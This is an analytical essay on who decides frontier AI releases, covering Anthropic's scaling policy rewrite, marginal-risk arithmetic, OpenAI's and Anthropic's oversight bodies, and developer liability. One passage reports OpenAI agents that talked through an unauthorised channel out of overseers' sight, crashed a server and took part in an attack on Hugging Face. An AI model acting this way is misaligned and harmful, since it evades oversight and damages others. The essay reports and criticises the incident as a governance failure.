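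Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were too ambiguous to convince anyone else that the danger had arrived. Political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so governments were slow to act on safety. And one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

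All this stemmed from a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses influence. The old policy also discouraged candour, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a halt.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), a post written in a personal capacity, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund were more critical, saying that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct people who believed it.

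Their main objection is that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway will draw less. A pause would also have been a believable signal of danger because it is costly. They worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will weaken their own without adding any transparency, and they ask why a company that blames a collective action problem is not pushing harder for regulation. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

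Yet Williams and Freund became more favourable the longer they looked. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Its risk reports explain why it went ahead with particular models, including internal ones, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost was similar.

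Their judgement rests partly on a guess about what Anthropic would have done under pressure, and the six-week delay it announced on November 30 complicates it. The delay applies to the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So Anthropic will sometimes delay a release when no rule requires it to. But outsiders could not have predicted this pause from the policy, and they have no agreed standard for judging whether it ends too soon.

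### The later versions, and a threshold that Anthropic met

Four more versions followed between April and July 2026, and none restored the pause. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance, and required Anthropic to disclose whenever it redacts the public version. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2.

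Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also reworked the threshold for automated research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects two normal years of overall progress in one year, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and two years of progress in one would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times.

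METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice reviewed Anthropic's reporting on this risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered models in use on July 15. This time METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

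Anthropic's public report put the acceleration in AI progress below the threshold, a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a decision this close to the threshold depended on judgement.

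Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This counts against the suspicion that the company kept redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it. But Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public, so outsiders cannot fully check the decision.

The consequences are modest. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, examine its models' alignment more systematically, and publish the results subject to outside review. It must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the catastrophic risk. In the first case, Anthropic can slow down without losing its lead.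 In the second, the delay keeps it from being less careful than its competitors. In a close race among developers with uneven safeguards, neither condition is met, so Anthropic has no duty to delay.

The non-binding goals have had some effect. By April, Anthropic had launched the security projects on its roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The goal was for the system to do this at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme, and Anthropic itself set that goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

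### Marginal risk

Escape clauses and delay conditions like these rest on marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what other developers' models already create. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers each run models with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Without the fifth developer, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, so the fifth can truthfully say that it adds only about 1.8 percentage points.

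If the rule is that a release may add no more than 2 percentage points of risk, all five developers pass, since each can treat its own models as the addition and everyone else's as given. Yet the total risk is almost 10%, which hardly anyone would accept if asked about it directly. The test also gets easier to pass as the total risk rises. With twenty such developers, the total would be about 33%, and the twentieth would add less than 1.4 points.

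It is fairly generous to assume that the five models' risks are independent. If one terrorist group could do the same damage with any of the models, the fifth might add almost no risk. Each developer could then claim a marginal risk near zero, even though together they had made the attack possible.

The developer replies that staying out would barely help, because the total risk would still be 7.8% if the fifth developer withdrew. The total might not fall at all. If the fifth developer's customers moved to the other four and this raised each one's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total would be 1 − 0.975⁴, again about 9.6%, and the industry would have lost a developer that may have been doing useful safety research.

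I think this reply cannot be dismissed, but it covers only what one company's withdrawal would achieve if nobody else changed course, which is a narrower question than the one the public cares about. It doesn't make a 9.6% risk acceptable, and all five companies could make the same argument, including the least careful. Companies also have alternatives to release besides withdrawal. If the fifth developer cut its own risk to 0.5% by improving its safeguards, the total would fall to about 8.2%, which is most of the benefit of leaving the market without the loss of its research.

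Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report when marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August edition for covering both absolute and marginal risk. The rule has a gap, though, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority it limits, makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy and so helps decide whether marginal risk has played a "major" role.

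### Setting the level and checking it

Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and someone has to check whether a model stays within that limit. Checking takes technical skill and access to the company's data. METR's reviews suggest that outsiders can do much of it, although Anthropic could redact non-public information and METR could not overrule the company. Choosing the limit is a different kind of task because it means deciding how much risk other people must accept.

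At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose the thresholds, the board approves them, and the same two executives judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. Even if everyone involved is honest, the company can change a standard when it becomes awkward to meet. The February 2026 rewrite may have been justified, but Anthropic both approved it and benefited from it.

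Anthropic seems to agree that this should not last. Its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles. Three of them (risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators) are mainly about checking. The other two, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole, would require somebody to choose the limits.

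Vague wording can unintentionally leave that choice to the checker. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm "significantly more likely". One checker might take "significantly" to mean a tenth of a percentage point and another might allow two points, as in the example of the five developers. Anthropic defends the wording by saying that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards will be enough. That is a good reason to leave the methods open, but a much weaker reason to leave the tolerable level of harm unstated.

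Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a company, or ideally a regulator, first set an acceptable level of risk. Experts would use that level to choose capability thresholds, and day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the thresholds, because direct estimates of catastrophic risk are still unreliable. A public body could then set the level without having to run the tests. One objection is that few legislatures could keep up with a company like Anthropic, which has rewritten its policy five times in 2026. But most of those revisions concerned definitions and procedures, and the level of risk that people will tolerate probably changes far more slowly than the best way to measure it.

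A single company also lacks the information and power to set the acceptable level of risk by itself. To keep the total risk from five equally risky developers at 1%, each would have to stay below about 0.2%, a tenth of the 2% in the example. With ten developers, the limit would be about 0.1% each. A developer cannot work out its share without knowing how many others there are and how much risk each is taking, and it cannot make them stay within theirs.

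## Boards, trusts and nonprofits that can stop a release

At most frontier developers, the executives who approve a release answer only to the company's board. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added another body above management. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust picks most of Anthropic's directors. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a particular release, but Anthropic's trust can only change who sits on the board, and the board could then halt a release.

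### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and OpenAI's investors had no vote on it. But most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

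In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority without real authority. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and in computing power that Microsoft supplied, and the researchers could have moved within weeks. The board could replace the chief executive, but it couldn't make several hundred people work for the replacement. The directors also explained very little, so the staff had no strong reason to accept the damage to the company.

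The crisis is limited evidence about release decisions because the board was not trying to stop a model. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. Blocking one launch would also threaten employees much less than removing a popular leader, since they would keep their jobs and could probably launch the model later. Still, a board that overrules management needs a reason it can state and people who will carry out its decision, and OpenAI's directors had neither.

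### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake. Two state attorneys general had a say in the change because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

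The California Attorney General (2025) agreed, in a memorandum listing OpenAI's commitments, not to object to the restructuring. Delaware obtained very similar commitments. The most unusual is that, on safety and security issues, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

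This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors could decide that a large profit justified a small risk to other people. OpenAI's directors are not permitted to reason that way about safety. However, the mission is broad enough that a determined director could restate many commercial arguments in its terms, for example by arguing that a profitable release pays for safety research or keeps a less careful rival from taking the lead.

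The memorandum assigns most of the work to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees safety practices in both developing and deploying models. Through a contract between the nonprofit and the company, it has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can also require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. The committee can therefore intervene because it considers a rule too lenient, without having to show that management broke one.

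If the committee does nothing, a launch that requires its approval cannot go ahead, but a launch that it only has the power to halt can. The memorandum contains both kinds of language, and OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle which applies. OpenAI also has not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, and a narrow definition could leave the committee with little to approve.

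The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company but may attend all its board and committee meetings. The chair also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. OpenAI also promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit board. Without such rules, the same people would approve a launch as company directors and then review it as nonprofit directors responsible for the mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

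Enforcement is mostly up to the two states. Only the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit are parties to the California memorandum, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute between them. The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The attorneys general can defend the committee's powers, but these terms give state officials no vote on whether to release a model, so the committee has to decide when to use its powers.

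### How the committee has used its powers

The best evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. He added that its questions or requests for data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back.

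Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, called this encouraging in its September review. The coalition regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the committee. But it also notes that the public knows little about when or why the committee used its powers. Management may have put up no resistance because it respects the committee, or because the committee has only asked for delays that management could easily accept. As far as outsiders know, neither request was a final refusal.

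Most of the review's criticism concerns the nonprofit's capacity to oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works on oversight full-time. The nonprofit had hired staff for grantmaking and operations, but in September it still had no chief executive. Although the nonprofit's committee can overrule the public benefit corporation on safety, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

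If the committee has no analysts, the nonprofit could probably fix that itself. Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. If analysts are missing, it is probably because the board hasn't insisted on any.

Aghion and Tirole's formula gives a rough sense of how much influence full-time analysts might add to the part-time committee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the committee masters the evidence for 10% of launches and management does so for 90%. The committee's own judgement then settles 10% of launches, and management's settles 90% of the rest, or 81% of the total. If analysts allowed the committee to master the evidence for half of launches, its share would rise to 50% and management's would fall to 45%, without any new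 legal power for the committee.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 raised harder questions about what the committee knows. According to the coalition's review, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

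A power to halt releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's oversight also covers development, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. It has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, partly because of this incident. The evidence for that seems thin, because directors who cared only about the mission could have overseen the same failure if nobody had told them about it. Showing a breach would require some sign that directors weighed money against safety. The incident better supports the coalition's complaint about staff and information, since a committee that hears about problems only from the managers it oversees may hear about them late.

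In September, after the review had found no second director who served only the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. He would attend the for-profit board's meetings without a vote. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, so the committee gained someone who can question the company's technical claims. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will stay out of all its model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI, so the government loses his help with its own testing.

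Two conflicts of interest remain. The coalition notes that both directors who joined the two boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The foundation also funds its charitable work from its own stake, which was worth close to $200 billion in September, so a nonprofit director who blocked a very profitable release would reduce the foundation's future grants. Under the memorandum, directors are to put the mission first, but medical research and safety can both serve the mission, and they could favor opposite decisions about a release.

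A share listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would be another test. The coalition wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit's voting rights and the committee's contract would remain in force afterward.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no close equivalent to OpenAI's committee. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The trust owns a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors it could elect was to increase gradually, and it can now fill four of the seven seats.

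Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement should make trustees independent enough to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. It lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. In October 2026, the trustees were the global health expert Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. None had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

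That may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes different skills from judging a biological-weapons test. It would matter more if the trustees had to assess a particular model.

Accounts of the trust's power over particular decisions differ somewhat. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes an opaque trust that can block important company decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described a weaker role for the trust, selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. The trust's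 power over an ordinary launch therefore seems indirect.

The trustees also have limited information before a launch. They receive risk reports only after executives have signed off, and possibly after the launch. They get advance notice of certain key board actions, but a model launch may not be one of them, since executives normally make that decision. However, both the board and the trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

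Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that Anthropic will launch a model on Friday, and they think this is a mistake. They can advise management to wait. If management refuses, they can appeal to the board, which could order a delay. If the board also refuses, they can remove some of the directors they elected, find replacements who agree with them, and wait for the new board to meet and instruct the chief executive. This would be hard to finish by Friday, so in practice the trust has to rely on directors knowing that it could replace them later.

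Replacing directors after a bad launch would still help somewhat. Anthropic mostly offers its models through its own services, so a new board could withdraw a model after its release.

### Who controls Anthropic after its share listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe five kinds of ordinary stock, only one of which the public could buy.

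| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including elections for three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
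| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's seven founders can win any general shareholder vote with the single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock does not dilute this share, and that each founder would keep a say over it even after giving away 98% of their own shares. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days.

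This protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster releases, but the founders still have a financial interest in the company. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

The trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but a vacancy can leave it without a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post from October, lists three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and one empty trust seat. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so if the directors had split evenly over whether to delay a launch,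 Dario Amodei would have decided. The trust could give its appointees a majority by filling the empty seat.

Even then, one of the trust's four seats is open to challenge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), says that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for a "designated" director, or its removal of that director without cause. Anthropic's employees then vote on the disputed choice or removal. If this applies to only one seat, the trust and the founders can each be sure of three directors, and the designated director would decide any split between them. This would fit Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

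The founders also have a say in whether such a vote takes place. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

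In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to walk out. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a similar conflict, but nobody can tell in advance which way they would vote. Employees with valuable shares might side with management against a trust that wanted to slow down. But some of Anthropic's staff have been more alarmed in public than the company has, so they might equally back a cautious director.

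Ending the trust would probably be harder. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It gave no percentages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, found that amending the charter to change the trust required a special stockholder threshold and approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, so the trust's appointees could block an amendment if they voted together.

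Before the listing, loops examined the certificate, which let Anthropic convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. The post infers that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public.

The Class F share could weaken the protection a supermajority requirement gives the trust, because the founders would start with about half the votes. In a hypothetical case where ending the trust required two-thirds of all votes and the founders' 50.1% counted, they would need only about a third of the remaining votes. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of them.

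The prospectus also provides for the case where the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions require directors to balance several interests, so a new owner could choose directors who would balance them differently.

For now, the founders have the strongest position. Two of them run the company, the founders control general shareholder votes, and the trust cannot easily act against them in the time available before a launch. The trust's influence should grow when founders leave, because the Class F share will eventually lapse and the Class T share has no expiry date. At that stage the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so replacing it will take longer. This would help a cautious board resist impatient investors,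 but it would also make a reckless board equally hard to remove.

### Developers where management decides

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division have no comparable nonprofit or trust above them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and spent years seeking a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks in 2021. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes, so the board could hardly stop a release he was determined to make. Such founder control is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

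Under an ordinary structure, everyone knows who is responsible. If a committee also reviews launches, the chief executive may take less care because of that review, while the committee relies on the chief executive's summary. A controlling founder who becomes worried can also stop a launch in an afternoon, without persuading anyone. But if the founder isn't worried and someone else in the company is, that person has nobody with a separate mandate to appeal to.

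The companies differ less in everyday decisions than their share structures suggest. At Anthropic and OpenAI, too, executives normally make release decisions, and the special oversight bodies matter only when those executives are wrong and someone else finds out in time to intervene.

### Whether corporate structures can restrain catastrophic risk

Shortly after OpenAI's crisis, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that unusual corporate structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. A company can write any purpose into its charter, but it still has to attract money and scarce talent. Investors without votes can withhold funds, and employees with shares can leave. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the resulting shift towards profit "amoral drift". In OpenAI's crisis, investors had no formal way to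 reverse the board's decision, but with the staff's help they got it reversed. Tallarita returned to the subject this November, when he discussed Anthropic's prospectus with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

Making directors and trustees financially independent removes their financial reason to favour a launch. They can still be as passive as those with a stake in it, because independence alone gives them no strong reason to spend weeks studying the evidence or endure a public fight.

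Catastrophic risk adds the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause commitment. Workers benefit from a raise approved by their company's board whatever competitors do, but even a perfect committee at OpenAI would still leave the public exposed to other developers' models.

Boards, trusts and nonprofits can act before a release, while most public controls cannot. California's law does not require approval before a launch, lawsuits come after damage is done, and the federal directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026 arrived after one of them was already on general sale. Officials sometimes ask for changes before a launch, so corporate bodies are not the only early check. But OpenAI's committee has written power to block a release beforehand, and its chair can see the same papers as the company's directors.

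Kolter's testimony gives this reply some support, because the committee changed the timing of at least two releases without a revolt. Amodei's recent delays do not, because management chose them. Tallarita's critics have no example of a committee or trust that refused a very valuable release, held out for months and kept its members in their seats. Until that happens, it is reasonable to think that such bodies can improve decisions when caution means giving up fairly little, and that nobody knows whether they would hold out when it means giving up a great deal.

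The sceptics' argument is a good reason not to rely on corporate structures alone, but it is not a reason to remove them before something better exists. Some of these structures' weaknesses are easy to fix. OpenAI could give its committee full-time analysts and publish the contract that defines its approval right, and Anthropic could promise to tell its trustees about every major launch in time for them to object. These changes would not bind any competitor, but they would make it easier to tell whether a veto could actually stop a release.

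The table below shows how the main bodies stood in late 2026.

| Body | Formal powers over releases | Independence | Information | Staff | Known uses of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release or require safeguards; also has an approval right of uncertain scope | Part of the nonprofit; Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the for-profit company | Chair receives everything that company directors regularly receive | Part-time directors; no dedicated staff publicly known | Two formal requests for delay; no known refusal |
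| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Most members sit on both boards; the foundation owns a large stake | Largely the same as the company's board | Mainly grantmaking and operations | None known over a release; dismissed Altman in 2023 and reversed |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors, with one seat open to challenge; must approve risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Trustees have no financial interest and choose their successors | Risk reports after executives approve them; notice of certain board actions | Little public information | None known |
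| Anthropic's board | Can instruct or replace the chief executive | Includes two founders; the founders' share elects three members | Risk reports; has a safety and risk committee | Relies on company staff | None known |
| Management at Google DeepMind and Meta | Makes the decision | None from the company | Direct access to the company's tests | The company's own | No separate body to veto management |

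## How commercial motives affect the decision

People can object to a developer deciding on its own releases without doubting its honesty. They argue that the developer collects much of the gain from a release, that other people would bear most of the harm, that the developer cannot lose more than it owns, and that it judges its own evidence about the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he did not delay Anthropic's share listing.

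*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that AI innovation could impose excessive negative externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) on society, and that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although they did not necessarily endorse every claim.

### When a release pays

Let *G* be the company's gain from a release, *W* the most it could lose in a disaster, and *p* the probability of that disaster. A company that looks only at expected profit goes ahead if

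*G* > *pW*

Now let *S* be the benefit to everyone else and *H* the total harm, including the company's own loss. Society as a whole gains if

*G* + *S* > *pH*

The company therefore accepts any *p* below *G*/*W*, while society should accept only values below (*G* + *S*)/*H*. Two invented cases show how far apart these limits can be.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain (*G*) | $10 billion | $1 billion |
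| Others' benefit (*S*) | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| Company's worst loss (*W*) | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Total harm (*H*) | $100 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Company releases if *p* is below | 1% | 0.1% |
| Society gains if *p* is below | 0.05% | About 20% |

If the chance of disaster in the first case is 0.5%, the company expects to gain $5 billion and releases the model, even though society's expected loss is $450 billion. If the chance in the second case is 1%, the company expects to lose $9 billion and holds the model back, so society misses an expected gain of $191 billion.

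A company is too willing to deploy an AI system when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit, for example if it would bear 1% of the harm and collect 20% of the benefit. It is too cautious when its share of the harm is larger. A company might bear all the harm and collect about 0.5% of the benefit if its model made medicines much cheaper to discover but earned it very little.

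The second case is more plausible than it looks. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If that held for AI, a company that could lose $1 trillion would be too bold only about disasters costing more than $50 trillion. But Nordhaus's figure probably understates the problem for frontier models. When several developers offer similar models, much of what one gains from a release is business taken from the others, which adds nothing to society's total gain. Customers who could have used a rival's model also benefit less from the new one.

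A body that counted only harm would make a different mistake by treating *G* and *S* as zero. It would refuse every release with any chance of disaster, including the one in the second case. An official who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for benefits has some reason to act this way. Economists have long made this complaint about drug approval.

### Damage that a company cannot pay for

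In the first case, the company loses only $1 trillion because it has nothing more to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on making it safe. The right amount of spending on care, *x*, is the amount that minimises

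*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

where *L* is the damage from an accident and *p*(*x*) is its probability, which falls as care increases. A company with assets *y* that are smaller than *L*, if it is neutral about risk and must pay for any accident it causes, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore stops spending on safety too early.

Shavell found that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. Even a company that could pay only part of the damages has a strong reason to meet the standard. But a court has to know what proper care is, and few precedents settle this for AI agents. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Yet legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough,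 and it is unsettled whether the developer or the user is responsible for harm that a model contributes to.

Several members of Congress have proposed liability rules for AI. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Their bill includes criminal liability, and the threat of prison could deter executives even when their company could not pay for the damage. More proposals may follow in January, when Democrats take control of Congress (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

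OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, explains that the bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published a safety plan would not be liable unless it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposes the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and the law professor Gabriel Weil calls the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists a referral in February as the last action.

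The release model could be used to defend such a shield. In the second case, a company holds back a very beneficial product because it would bear all the harm, so limiting its liability would bring its decision closer to what society needs. But SB 3444 removes liability for the largest disasters, where developers are already most likely to bear only part of the harm. The argument better supports a shield for smaller accidents.

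More liability doesn't solve the problem for the largest disasters, because no court can collect $100 trillion from a company that has $1 trillion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) generally favours using liability to encourage safe development, but accepts that tort law cannot prevent all harms because it applies after the harm has occurred.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for some of the danger in advance, through premiums that rise with the risk. If insurance were optional, a developer that could not pay for a disaster would have little reason to buy enough cover. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that someone else would otherwise have borne.

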